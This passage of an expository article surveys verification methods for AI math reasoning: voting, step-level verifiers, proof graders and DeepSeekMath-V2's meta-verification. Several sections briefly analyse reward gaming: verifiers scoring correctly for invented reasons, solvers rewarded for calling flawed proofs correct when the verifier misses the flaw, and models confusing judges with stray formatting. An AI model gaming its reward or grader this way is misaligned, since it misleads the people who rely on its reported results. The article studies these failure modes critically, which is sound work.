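Very hard problems may also be harder to check. Bilal and colleagues used a step-level verifier to steer the solver as it wrote, and had the system choose a search strategy for each problem. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.8% with a single attempt to 65.4%, but the gains were smaller on the hardest level, which they attribute to less reliable verification. Their baseline was a single attempt rather than a vote using equal compute, so the two results don't directly conflict. A verifier has more room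 to help on hard problems, provided it can still recognize a correct solution.

The amount of computation needed also depends on the quality of the verifier. When Singhi and colleagues compared two verifiers based on Llama-3.1-8B, the trained one needed up to 16 times less computation than the prompted one to reach the same performance. In most of their experiments, good results took at least 32 checks per solution, which suggests that individual checks were unreliable. A verifier that needed only two or three checks would use far less computation, so the multiples in the table may well overstate what current models need.

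Voting works only when a program can match final answers, so it can't be used for most proofs, whatever the budget. Gupta and colleagues chose GPQA for their cost comparison because its answers are multiple-choice letters. For AIME or MATH, they would first have had to decide which expressions were equivalent.

Even on GPQA, the result was inconclusive. Both methods could decline to answer. The step-checking system answered 35% of the time, and 87.6% of those answers matched the key. Voting over eight solutions, which used about as many written tokens, answered 35 of the 100 questions and got 82.9% of them right. The 4.8-point difference in accuracy has a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5. With 30 solutions, voting answered 41% of the questions and got 92.7% of them right, but it used 1.57 times as many tokens as the step-checking system, counting both read and written tokens.

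Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2026) report that small discriminative verifiers, which score solutions without writing any text, match or beat generative verifiers at equal computation when combined with self-consistency. On easy problems, the solver may not need a separate check. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) tests a system that checks only selected answers, which uses less compute than checking them all. On GSM8K, allowing the solver a longer first attempt worked about as well as this system and used fewer tokens.

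### Comparing candidates before judging them

When there are many candidates, most of the cost goes on repeatedly checking solutions that have little chance of winning. A knockout avoids this by having a model compare candidates in pairs and keep the better one from each pair. Mahdavi and colleagues combined a knockout with repeated judging, so that only the candidates that survive the early rounds get a full set of checks. For 256 proofs, the costs of choosing one are as follows, with one model call for each comparison or judgement:

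| Method | Calls |
|---|---|
| Compare every pair | 32,640 |
| Judge each proof 32 times | 8,192 |
| Knockout down to 16, then judge each 32 times | 752 |
| Knockout down to a single winner | 255 |

A full knockout uses the least compute, but one wrong comparison can eliminate the only correct proof. If that proof has a 0.9 probability of winning each comparison, it reaches the last 16 after four rounds about 66% of the time, but survives all eight rounds only 43% of the time. Stopping the knockout at 16 means that the later, closer choices are based on 32 judgements of each proof instead. However, the knockout rounds have to run one after another, while the judgements can all run at once.

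With GPT-OSS-120B as both solver and judge, the combined method answered every AIME 2025 problem correctly in all eight runs. On problems with final answers, it did better overall than voting or a knockout alone. Mahdavi's team also tried it on one proof problem from the 2025 US olympiad, using the numbers in the table. The method selected a correct proof half the time, while the baseline never did. They chose that problem because it was at the limit of the solver's ability, so the result shows that the method can help but not how often.

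*$V_1$* (2026) also finds that comparing solutions in pairs works better than scoring them one at a time, including in tests where both methods use the same number of model calls.

### Stopping early and checking briefly

Shortening both the solutions and the checks also saves computation. Reasoning models often keep double-checking themselves after they reach an answer. *Solve-Detect-Verify* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2025) pauses the solver at words such as "hmm", asks it whether its solution is complete, and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" is more probable, the solver stops and a verifier checks the solution.

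The verifier first writes several short checks, each giving the first wrong step or stating that there is none. If enough of them agree, the system accepts their verdict. Otherwise, the verifier writes one or more long checks, and the system uses their verdict instead. When the verifier reports an error, the solver uses the feedback to write one new solution, which the system accepts without another check.

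Short checks use roughly 27 to 40 times fewer tokens than long ones, but without special training they raise many false alarms. Zhong's team therefore trained the verifier by reinforcement learning on about 1,500 solutions whose first error was known.

In tests of the system, the solver was a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. On AIME 2024, stopping early cut token use to 67% of the solver's usual amount. Adding eight short checks, with long ones where needed, raised token use to 96%, while accuracy rose from 56.6% to 73.3%, or from 17 problems to 22. On a set of Chinese olympiad problems, early stopping alone lowered accuracy from 55.5% to 44.4%. Adding the checks returned accuracy to 55.5% with 80% of the usual tokens, so the only gain there was lower token use.

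Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) report 83.3% on AIME 2024 in the later version of their paper, presented at ACL. In the 2025 version, the system needed 16 solutions per problem to get above 83%. They also report in the ACL version that the verifier located errors better than GenPRM-32B, a larger model that checks step by step, while using about 2.3 times less computation.

The rule of writing a long check only when the short checks disagree can fail, because checks by the same model tend to share errors. If all eight short checks miss the word "each" in Tim's problem, they agree, and the system accepts the wrong solution without a long check.

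### Checking only the claims that matter

*Claim-Level Reliability Assessment for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each solution once and uses the result to weight its vote. The solver ends each solution with five claims that its answer depends on. In a second call, the same model receives only the problem and these claims, and looks for a decisive flaw in each claim. If a share $s$ of the claims passes this check, the solution's vote counts for $s^5$. One refuted claim reduces a vote to 0.33, and two reduce it to 0.08.

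In the invented table for Tim's problem, five solutions ended in 42 and two in 34. Suppose the five solutions ending in 42 all claim that the bundle costs 8 dollars, and the checker refutes that claim and no others. The answer 42 then gets 1.64 votes and 34 gets 2, so the correct answer, 34, wins even though fewer solutions reached it.

Xu's team compared generating 32 solutions and checking each one once with generating 64 solutions and taking a vote. Both methods use 64 model calls. Two of the models, Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3.5-27B, date from 2026. The ranges cover four sets of hard problems.

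| Model | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | +7.1 to +12.1 | +22% to +48% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0 to +2.6 | −0.4% to −14.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.4 to +4.7 | −36% to −40% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.4 to +5.0 | −22% to −24% |

The same number of calls can take different amounts of computation, because the length of a check varies so much between models. On the HMMT 2025 set, the token totals imply that a check was about 0.3 times as long as a solution for GPT-OSS-20B and 1.7 times as long for Gemma, assuming that listing the claims doesn't change the length of the solutions. Gemma's large gains therefore took more computation. The two GPT-OSS models usually gained accuracy while writing fewer tokens, which is better evidence that checking can beat voting with equal computation.

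Singhi and colleagues generally found voting better at a budget this small. Newer models may be better checkers, but the methods also use the verdicts differently. Singhi's team used best-of-N, which ignores how many solutions agree, so it can reject a correct majority answer when scores are unreliable. Xu's method keeps the vote and returns the majority answer if the checker refutes nothing. With GPT-OSS-20B on HMMT 2025, a plain vote over the 32 solutions was right 75.1% of the time, and adding the checks raised this to 79.6%. Voting over 64 solutions gave about the same accuracy, 80.0%, but the method with checks used 36% fewer tokens.

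Xu and colleagues note that voting sometimes does better than checking at intermediate budgets. With Qwen3.5-27B, voting already scored above 90% on three of the four sets, which left little for the checks to correct.

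## Judging each step or the whole solution

Xu's method checks five claims per solution, whereas a step-level verifier checks every step. The step-level verdicts show where the solver should start again. A step-level verifier can also score an unfinished solution, so a system can drop a bad start before the solver writes the rest.

The phrase "verify step by step" refers to two different methods. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on human verdicts for individual steps, and the classifier produces no written rationale. In Zhang's work, the phrase is a prompt, and the training filters checked only the final verdict.

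### A classifier trained on human step labels

Lightman's team at OpenAI had GPT-4 write solutions to MATH problems with one step per line, and people labelled the steps positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps were valid but made no progress or could mislead. For most of the dataset, the labellers stopped at the first negative step. They could see the final answer, but the team withheld the reference solution to avoid biasing them towards one method. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The team kept 500 other problems for testing, and these became MATH-500.

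To make good use of the labellers' time, the team mostly showed them solutions that the current verifier rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, because the verifier must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation, labels on solutions chosen this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on randomly chosen ones.

The step-level verifier got 78.2% of the test problems right when choosing among 1,860 solutions to each. It was well ahead of both voting and a verifier trained on final answers, which did only slightly better than voting, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it got 72.9% right, against 63.8% for the answer-trained verifier and 61.3% for voting. The comparison matters more than the 78.2% score, which is unremarkable by today's standards.

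However, the two verifiers had very different training data. The answer-trained one learned from about ten times as many solutions, picked at random. For a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues trained small verifiers on identical solutions with different labels, using the large step-level verifier in place of human labellers. Labels for each step gave the best results at every dataset size. Single labels for whole solutions worked better when they came from the large verifier than from checking the final answer, probably because the large verifier rejects some solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Part of the benefit of step labels on real data may therefore come from no longer marking such solutions as correct, and the rest from showing where the mistake is.

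Even with step labels, the verifier could still accept a step that misread the problem. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the problem asks for the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The solution counts 30 outcomes and five ways to swap matching colours, which gives 1/6. The verifier accepted the count of five, but Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour that Alice gave him, so there are ten ways and the answer is 1/3.

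### Getting step labels without people

Human labels are expensive, so many later projects estimate whether a step is correct by having a model continue from it many times. If $K$ continuations after step $t$ end in answers $a_1, \dots, a_K$, and $a^*$ is the reference answer, the success rate is

$$m_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}(a_j = a^*)$$

This replaces the human labeller with an answer key, so the verifier is reference-free only when it is used.

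The success rate can make a wrong step look valid or a valid step look wrong. Suppose 60% of continuations succeed before the step in Tim's candidate that prices the bundle, and 10% succeed after it because a few go back and correct the price to account for "each". A rule that accepts any step with a success rate above zero would accept the mistake. On a hard problem, every continuation from a valid step may fail. If each has a 2% chance of success, 32 continuations will all fail 52% of the time, and 128 will all fail 8% of the time.

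*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses both issues. It uses 128 continuations on the hardest problems and 32 on the easiest, and it accepts a step if the ratio $m_t/m_{t-1}$ is at least 0.8. The bundle step has a ratio of 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, so this rule rejects it.

Some methods don't use continuations. *ScalePRM* (2025) has a model check each step several times and combines the verdicts into a label, without an answer key. This is closer to reference-free training, but any mistake the checks share will end up in the labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) bases its step supervision for written proofs on Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs.

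### Turning step verdicts into one verdict

Lightman's verifier outputs a probability that each step is correct, and the solution's score is the product of these probabilities. If the verifier instead labels each step correct or incorrect, the obvious rule is to accept a solution only when every step passes. But this rule can reject many long solutions that are correct. If the verifier accepts a correct step 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, a correct 20-step solution passes with probability $0.98^{20}$, or 67%.

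| Chance that a correct step passes | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 98% | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 90% | 78% |

As with repeated checks, the loss is smaller if false alarms cluster in the same solutions. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that a verifier that has rejected one step becomes more likely to reject the next, so some clustering is likely when one rationale covers all the steps.

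False alarms make a verifier reject more solutions, but they don't make the accepted ones more likely to be correct. Suppose half of all 20-step solutions are correct, the others contain one wrong step each, and the verifier misses that step half the time. With no false alarms, 67% of accepted solutions are correct (precision) and 100% of correct solutions are accepted (recall). With a 2% false-alarm rate per step, precision is still about 66%, but recall drops to 67%, because false alarms remove correct and incorrect solutions at nearly the same rate. Judging steps separately improves precision only if it catches more of the wrong steps.

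For best-of-N, how step scores are combined matters less because the same rule applies to every candidate. Multiplying them still favours shorter solutions, since ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82 and twenty give 0.67. Taking the lowest step score avoids this, but Lightman's team found a difference of only three problems out of 500, with 78.2% solved using the product and 77.6% using the minimum.

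### Writing a rationale for each step

Khalifa and colleagues combined step labels with written checks in a verifier called ThinkPRM. They had QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, write checks of solutions from PRM800K, with a verdict on each step. They kept a check only if all its verdicts matched the human labels and it was not too long. They then trained ThinkPRM on 1,000 of these checks, which covered about 8,000 step labels, or roughly 1% of PRM800K. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, took 4.5 hours to train on one graphics processor.

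ThinkPRM gives the whole solution a single score, as Zhang's method does, and doesn't require every step to pass. The question "Is the solution correct?" comes after the rationale, and the score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The step labels influence what the model writes, but the score is calculated only from the probabilities of the final answer.

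The 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM outperformed a discriminative verifier built from the same model and trained on all of PRM800K. It led by 8% on 86 physics questions (about seven questions) and by 4.5% on 200 programming problems (about nine problems). Neither verifier had been trained on physics or code. The tests were small, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but the results are consistent with Mahan's finding that writing out a rationale helps most on unfamiliar material.

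Some of the improvement over a prompted judge comes from giving a usable verdict more often, rather than from better mathematics. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model failed to give one on 13% to 19% of the solutions in two tests, often because it kept rechecking or repeating itself until it ran out of tokens. Training reduced this to 2.3%. The smallest model gave no usable verdict on more than half of the solutions before training, so its rise from about 5 to 76 points mostly reflects learning to finish the task.

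The same paper also tests filtering rationales by their step verdicts. Khalifa's team trained one small verifier on 65,000 rationales whose step verdicts all matched the human labels, and another on 128,000 filtered only by the final verdict, much as Zhang's team had done. The first verifier was substantially better at guiding a search for solutions, despite being trained on about half the data. This supports the earlier concern that filtering only by the final verdict keeps too many unsound rationales.

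More checking helped ThinkPRM up to a point. When it chose among solutions to 100 MATH problems, averaging scores from four rationales beat using one, but eight were about as good as four. When a 1.5-billion-parameter version guided a search by scoring partial solutions as the solver wrote them, averaging over four rationales added more than 5 percentage points. The team also made the verifier continue its check with phrases such as "Let me double check." This improved its verdicts on 200 hard problems, while the untrained model got worse beyond 16,000 tokens. With the same number of tokens, separate rationales did about as well as, or slightly better than, one extended rationale.

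### Adding code to the check

GenPRM, Zhao and colleagues' verifier, writes out its reasoning about a step, then writes and runs a short program to test the step and reads the result before giving a verdict. QwQ-32B wrote the training rationales for solutions to MATH problems. The team discarded a solution if any of QwQ's step verdicts differed from the label derived from continuations, which removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 examples.

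They tested it on ProcessBench, a set of solutions to problems from four mathematics benchmarks in which people marked the first wrong step, if any. A verifier has to find that step or recognize that the solution is correct. The score, also called F1, is the harmonic mean of the success rates on flawed and correct solutions, rather than of precision and recall. These results date from April 2025.

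| Verifier | One check | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 61.9 | not reported |
| o1-mini, prompted | 87.9 | not reported |
| Discriminative, 7B, trained on PRM800K | 56.5 | not applicable |
| Discriminative, 72B, from Qwen | 78.3 | not applicable |
| Yes or no only, 7B, same data as GenPRM | 60.0 | not applicable |
| GenPRM, 1.5B | 57.3 | 63.4 |
| GenPRM, 7B | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| GenPRM, 32B | 77.6 | 82.6 |

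With eight checks, the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM outperformed a discriminative verifier ten times its size. All of them trailed o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024, so ProcessBench is probably too easy to show differences between the strongest current models. ThinkPRM's 14-billion-parameter version scored 87.3 and 85.7 on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, but those scores seem to be based on its final yes-or-no verdict. Giving that verdict is easier than finding the first wrong step, so the scores aren't comparable with those in the table.

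Running code added little to the written reasoning. With eight checks, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 79.3 with written reasoning alone and 80.5 when it also wrote and ran code. With code alone, it scored 66.5. Many mistakes, such as overlooking the word "each", are in the choice of calculation, and a program that repeats the wrong calculation will get the same wrong answer.

The drop to 66.5 also helps separate two possible explanations for Zhang's results, since the generative verifier there had both richer training text and the chance to reason before answering. Here the training was the same, and removing the reasoning when the model was used still lowered the score by 14 points. The control isn't perfect, because the model had learned to write code only after reasoning and may have done badly just because the format was unfamiliar.

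### Step-by-step judging of proofs

Mahdavi and colleagues got a much less favourable result on 429 proofs from ProofBench. They had GPT-OSS-120B, with no extra training, split each proof into steps. They then highlighted one step at a time, asked the model whether that step was correct, and accepted the proof only if every step passed.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
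| One verdict on the whole proof | 73.6% | 78.5% | 89.1% |
| Every step must pass | 89.4% | 36.4% | 85.1% |

These percentages imply that about 94 of the proofs were correct. Judging whole proofs accepted about 74 of them, along with 26 flawed ones. Judging step by step accepted 34 correct proofs and four flawed ones, so it avoided 22 wrong acceptances but rejected 40 more correct proofs. Accuracy is a poor measure of this loss, because a judge that rejected every proof would be right 78% of the time.

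Mahdavi's team attribute the drop in recall to the rule that every step must pass, which is plausible. If proofs had 20 steps and false alarms were independent, a judge that accepted 95% of correct steps would have a recall of only 36%. But random false alarms would have left precision roughly unchanged, and it rose by 16 points. Looking at one step at a time must have made the judge stricter on flawed proofs in particular.

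A stricter prompt can have a similar effect without splitting the proof. When the team told the same model to judge the whole proof at once and accept it only if every step was rigorously justified, precision was 95.0% and recall 26.2%. Judging steps separately may therefore improve precision mostly by raising the threshold for acceptance.

### When finer checking is worth the compute

In *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*, Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026) try to derive when a system should check individual steps rather than whole solutions. In their model, finer checking makes each verdict more accurate but leaves less computation for writing solutions. They conclude that whole-solution checks are better for easy problems on small compute budgets, and step checks are better for hard problems or large budgets.

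The trade-off is real, but the analysis gives weak support for this rule. It assumes from the start that finer checks are more accurate, which was not true of Mahdavi's proofs. The paper's own results on MATH-500 also contradict part of the conclusion:

| Problems and number of candidates | Whole-solution checks | Step checks |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, 4 | 88.3% | 85.7% |
| Easy, 32 | 89.7% | 87.4% |
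| Hard, 4 | 41.2% | 43.8% |
| Hard, 32 | 55.4% | 63.1% |

Krasniqi and colleagues state that step checks do better on both easy and hard problems when the budget is large, but step checks scored 2.3 points lower on easy problems. The comparison changes the search method and the verifier as well as the level of detail, so the 7.7-point gain on hard problems may also have another cause. The paper's system, which chooses the level of detail for each problem, beat the best fixed method on AIME by 3.4 points, or one problem in 30.

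Lightman's results don't fit the rule neatly either. The step-level verifier did better at every level of difficulty, and on the easiest problems the answer-trained verifier got slightly worse as the number of candidates grew. Difficulty and budget probably matter less than how reliable the step verdicts are and how the system uses them.

### Reconciling the results

Much of the disagreement may come from comparing different tasks. Lightman's verifier only ranked solutions, whereas Mahdavi's judge accepted or rejected each proof, and wrongly flagging one step was enough to reject a correct proof. Mahdavi's experiment doesn't show whether the same step verdicts would have ranked the proofs well.

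Another difference is that Lightman, Khalifa and Zhao trained their verifiers on step labels, whereas Mahdavi's team only prompted a general model. Proofs are also harder to divide into steps than school calculations, since a step may be true but insufficiently justified, or may make sense only after a later argument. A judge that focuses on one step could mistake either kind of step for an error.

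Khalifa's tests of different prompts suggest a compromise, which is to ask the model to find the first wrong step and then give an overall verdict. On hard ProcessBench problems, the untrained 14-billion-parameter model scored 77.7 and 76.6 with this prompt, compared with 72.8 and 67.8 when asked for a single yes or no. Asking for a separate verdict on every step gave 73.3 and 71.4, and with QwQ-32B-Preview this was the worst of the three prompts. Looking for a specific error seems to help even when judging every step does not.

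A direct test would use one verifier on one set of proofs and vary only how it reaches its final verdict. The verifier could require every step to pass, tolerate one or two objections, or read all the step comments before deciding. Comparing precision at equal recall would show whether step verdicts add information or merely make the judge stricter, and ranking the same proofs would show whether step verdicts also help select proofs. Hard2Verify, a benchmark that Pandit, Xu and colleagues released in 2025 for judging steps in open-ended, frontier-level mathematics, would suit this test better than ProcessBench. If step verdicts still gave higher precision at the same recall, Mahdavi's result would reflect a problem with the rule for combining them. If they did not, a stricter judge of whole proofs would work as well with far fewer calls.

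## Checking proofs that have no final answer

A proof problem states its conclusion at the start. A solver asked to prove that $n^3-n$ is divisible by 6 for every whole number $n$ will end every attempt with that statement, whether or not the argument supports it. A program therefore can't label training proofs by comparing final answers, the way it did with GSM8K solutions. Self-consistency fails too, because every attempt has the same final answer.

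Experts can check proofs without an answer key, but they are slow and scarce. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten lemmas from their current research, and OpenAI ran an internal model on all of them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that solutions to such problems are hard to verify without expert review. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that experts judged about five of the ten solutions correct.

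DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, is an attempt to get more out of limited expert grading. Its verifier first learned from experts' scores and, by the end of training, labelled new proofs without them.

### Learning from expert scores

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs and revised them over several rounds, because its first drafts tended to be short and full of errors. Experts then scored a sample of the proofs. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound one with small errors or missing details, and 0 to one with a fatal error or a severe gap.

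For the divisibility problem, a full proof would factor $n^3-n$ into $(n-1)n(n+1)$ and point out that, of three consecutive numbers, at least one is even and exactly one is divisible by 3. A proof with the factors and the result but no reasoning to connect them might get 0.5. Testing the numbers from 1 to 10 and concluding that the statement is always true would get 0.

The verifier reads the problem, the proof and these general criteria. It writes an analysis that lists any faults, then gives a score $s'$. If the experts' score is $s$, its reward during reinforcement learning is

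$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

multiplied by a second term that is 1 if the output has the required layout and 0 otherwise.

This reward favours the middle score when the verifier is uncertain. If the verifier assigns a 45% chance to a flawless proof, 15% to a minor error and 40% to a fatal one, a score of 1 gets an average reward of 0.525, a score of 0 gets 0.475, and a score of 0.5 gets 0.575. A score of 0.5 can therefore mean either that the proof has a minor error or that the verifier couldn't determine whether it was flawless or fatally flawed.

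### Right scores for invented reasons

The score reward doesn't depend on the content of the analysis. For the proof that only tests ten numbers, the verifier could wrongly object that $4^3-4$ isn't 60, give a score of 0 and still receive the full reward. Similarly, the GSM8K verifier's correct "No" on Carol's song problem was based partly on an error that didn't exist.

Shao's team addressed this with meta-verification, which checks whether the faults in an analysis exist and whether they justify the score. Experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. The verifier's reward then became

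$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's grade. Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score with a worthless analysis now earns nothing. The team also trained the verifier on the graded analyses, so that one model could do both jobs.

The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied both these quality ratings and the training reward, so some of the gain could have come from the verifier learning to write whatever the meta-verifier rates highly. Ratings by people who had no part in the training would show whether it did. The unchanged accuracy suggests that the verifier could already recognize many bad proofs without correctly identifying their errors.

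### Labelling proofs without experts

As the solver improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and expert labelling became slower. The team first gave the experts several of the verifier's analyses of each proof, so that they could look at suspected faults instead of searching from scratch. Since reviewing suspected faults is what the meta-verifier does, they then automated the whole process:

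1. The verifier writes $n$ independent analyses of a proof.
2. For every analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier makes $m$ assessments, and a majority has to confirm the fault.
3. If at least $k$ of the analyses with the lowest score survive, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported fault survives, the proof gets a 1. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

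Suppose a proof gets a score of 1 in five of eight analyses, 0.5 in two and 0 in one. With $k=1$, the proof is labeled 0 if the meta-verifier confirms the objection behind the 0, even though five analyses contain no objections. If the meta-verifier rejects that objection but confirms one from an analysis that gave 0.5, the proof goes to an expert or is discarded.

This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks, but give no figure.

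Automatic labelling fails when a proof has a fault that no analysis reports. The meta-verifier examines only objections, so the flawed proof gets a 1, and the next verifier learns to approve it. More analyses would not necessarily help, because repeated checks by one model often make the same mistakes. Over several rounds of labelling, verifiers could permanently miss this kind of fault. Having experts occasionally review proofs labelled 1 would be a better safeguard than having them review disputed proofs.

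### Paying the solver to admit mistakes

DeepSeek's solver learned from the verifier's scores, but it was a poor judge of its own work. When it had to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the separate verifier easily found flaws. The team therefore made self-assessment part of the solver's reward:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \big(0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z\big)$$

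$R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_Z$ is the closeness of the solver's own score to the verifier's, multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade for the self-analysis. If that grade is always 1, the rewards are as follows.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Solver's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
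| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

The solver earns a higher reward for admitting a fatal flaw than for hiding it, and a much higher one for repairing it. It can therefore earn more by looking for faults before it submits. But the reward depends on the verifier's score, not on whether the proof is correct, so if the verifier misses a flaw, the solver earns the most by calling the proof correct.

### 64 proofs with 64 checks each

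For the hardest problems, the final model first wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, for a total of 4,096 analyses. Each round of revision then took the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and paired each with eight of its analyses, favoring those that reported faults. The model wrote a new proof for each pair, or 512 per round. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 analyses, or after 16 rounds. If every new proof also got 64 analyses, a full search would take more than half a million analyses for one problem.

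With this search the model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It solved four of six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO), with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. People graded these proofs, whereas the model's own verifier graded two of the paper's other tests.

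| Test | Problems | Who graded the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025, CMO 2024, Putnam 2024 | 24 | "mathematical experts", with no names or affiliations |
| IMO-ProofBench | 60 | DeepSeek's own experts, following the benchmark's guidelines |
| IMO shortlist 2024 | 31 | the model's own verifier, by majority of 32 analyses |
| In-house problems | 91 | the model's own verifier, by majority of 8 analyses |

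None of these gradings is clearly independent of the company. IMO-ProofBench comes from Google DeepMind and is different from the ProofBench of Ma and colleagues. IMO-ProofBench's creators supplied the rival systems' scores, so different people graded the company's system and its rivals.

The in-house results are the least reliable. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored higher than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas of mathematics, but the scores came from a verifier produced by the same process that trained DeepSeek's solver, and GPT-5 and Gemini had no such training. A solver trained on a verifier's scores should score well with that verifier, even if its mathematics is no better.

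In the contest results, the proofs of all 20 fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and the experts agreed that they were correct. For the other problems, the model typically found real faults in its own proofs. Revising each proof until it passed could easily have produced wrong proofs that the verifier accepts, but this apparently didn't happen on these problems. Twenty proofs are too few to rule it out, though, and competition problems have short proofs that use standard methods.

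### Checking and revising in a loop

Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, used DeepSeekMath-V2 as a judge to train SU-01, a much smaller solver with 30 billion parameters. DeepSeekMath-V2 graded each complete proof 0 or 1, and that grade was the reward. If an output contained stray formatting markers or severe repetition, the team gave the judge a fallback text instead, to keep the solver from earning rewards by confusing it.

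SU-01 was also trained to repair proofs. When fewer than half of its attempts at a problem passed, the failed attempts went into new prompts that asked the model to criticize the old proof, fix it and write a complete new one. These prompts made up about a fifth of later training batches. A failed repair did not produce another repair prompt, so that training would not keep returning to problems that were too hard for the model.

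SU-01 uses the same cycle on new problems, drafting a proof, checking it and revising it. The cycle raised its score on IMO-ProofBench from 57.6% to 70.2%. On the 2025 IMO and the 2026 US olympiad, SU-01 reached only bronze-medal level with a single attempt per problem, but with the cycle it scored 35 of 42 points on each, enough for gold. Li and colleagues published these results in May 2026, six months after DeepSeekMath-V2. SU-01 is a far smaller model, but it could reach a gold-medal score when it was trained with a good verifier and given time to revise.

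Loops become riskier when later work builds on earlier approvals. Liu describes Danus, a system in which several agents (models that work on a task over many steps) prove small facts and add them to a shared collection once a verifier accepts them. The agents that write the proofs can't approve them, and withdrawing a fact also removes everything that depends on it. For one theorem about matroids (abstract structures from combinatorics), the verifier accepted 3,157 facts, in chains up to 54 facts long. The final proof used 499 of those facts.

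A verifier with 99% precision would be excellent for competition proofs, but far from adequate for a proof that uses 499 accepted facts, because about five of them would be false. Even if only one accepted fact in a thousand were wrong, such a proof would have a 39% chance of containing at least one false fact, assuming that errors are independent. Liu reports that Danus did occasionally accept false facts, and compares the accumulation of false lemmas to a denial-of-service attack.

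### Three votes on a research theorem

The benchmark *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tests solvers on 398 theorems from 138 recent papers accepted at two conferences on theoretical computer science. The solver gets the statement, the definitions and the earlier work that the paper cites, but not the paper itself. Each theorem has a reference proof in its paper, but neither the solver nor the judges see it.

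Research proofs rely heavily on published results, and a verifier can't check from the proof alone whether a cited source contains the result the solver attributes to it. In an example from Liu, an agent needed a theorem from a copyrighted book but was instructed to quote every cited result in full. It instead cited a freely available survey, which gives the theorem only in a partial form that lacks the claim the proof needed. In *TCSAlgBench*, a separate step compares cited statements with their sources before the judging starts.

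Three runs of GPT-5.5 then judge the proof, and it passes if at least two accept it, a much weaker requirement than the 64 out of 64 in DeepSeek's search. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got an accepted proof for 23.6% of the theorems in at least one of five runs, and the best of four ways of organizing agents around GPT-5.5 reached 25.4%.

Counting a theorem as proved if any of five runs passes weakens the check further. If each judge independently had a 10% chance of accepting a wrong proof, one wrong proof would get two votes 2.8% of the time, but at least one of five wrong proofs would do so 13% of the time. One of the paper's authors read ten accepted proofs and found them all correct. This is reassuring, but it would not be very surprising even if a fifth of the accepted proofs were wrong.

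### Rejecting wrong proofs without losing right ones

When a solver produces hundreds of attempts at open problems, most will be wrong, and experts can't read them all. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) treat verification as a way to save expert time. The verifier should reject as many wrong proofs as possible while rejecting no more than a small share of the correct ones, such as 5%. This limit takes priority because correct proofs are rare and losing one may mean losing a discovery.

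If a share $p$ of the proofs is correct, and the verifier rejects a share $t$ of the wrong proofs and a share $f$ of the correct ones, the experts read on average

$$1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-t)}{p\,(1-f)}$$

proofs for every correct one they receive. With one correct proof in 20 and no verifier, that is 20. With $f=0.05$, a verifier that rejects 36% of wrong proofs brings it down to 13.8, and one that rejects 58% to 9.4.

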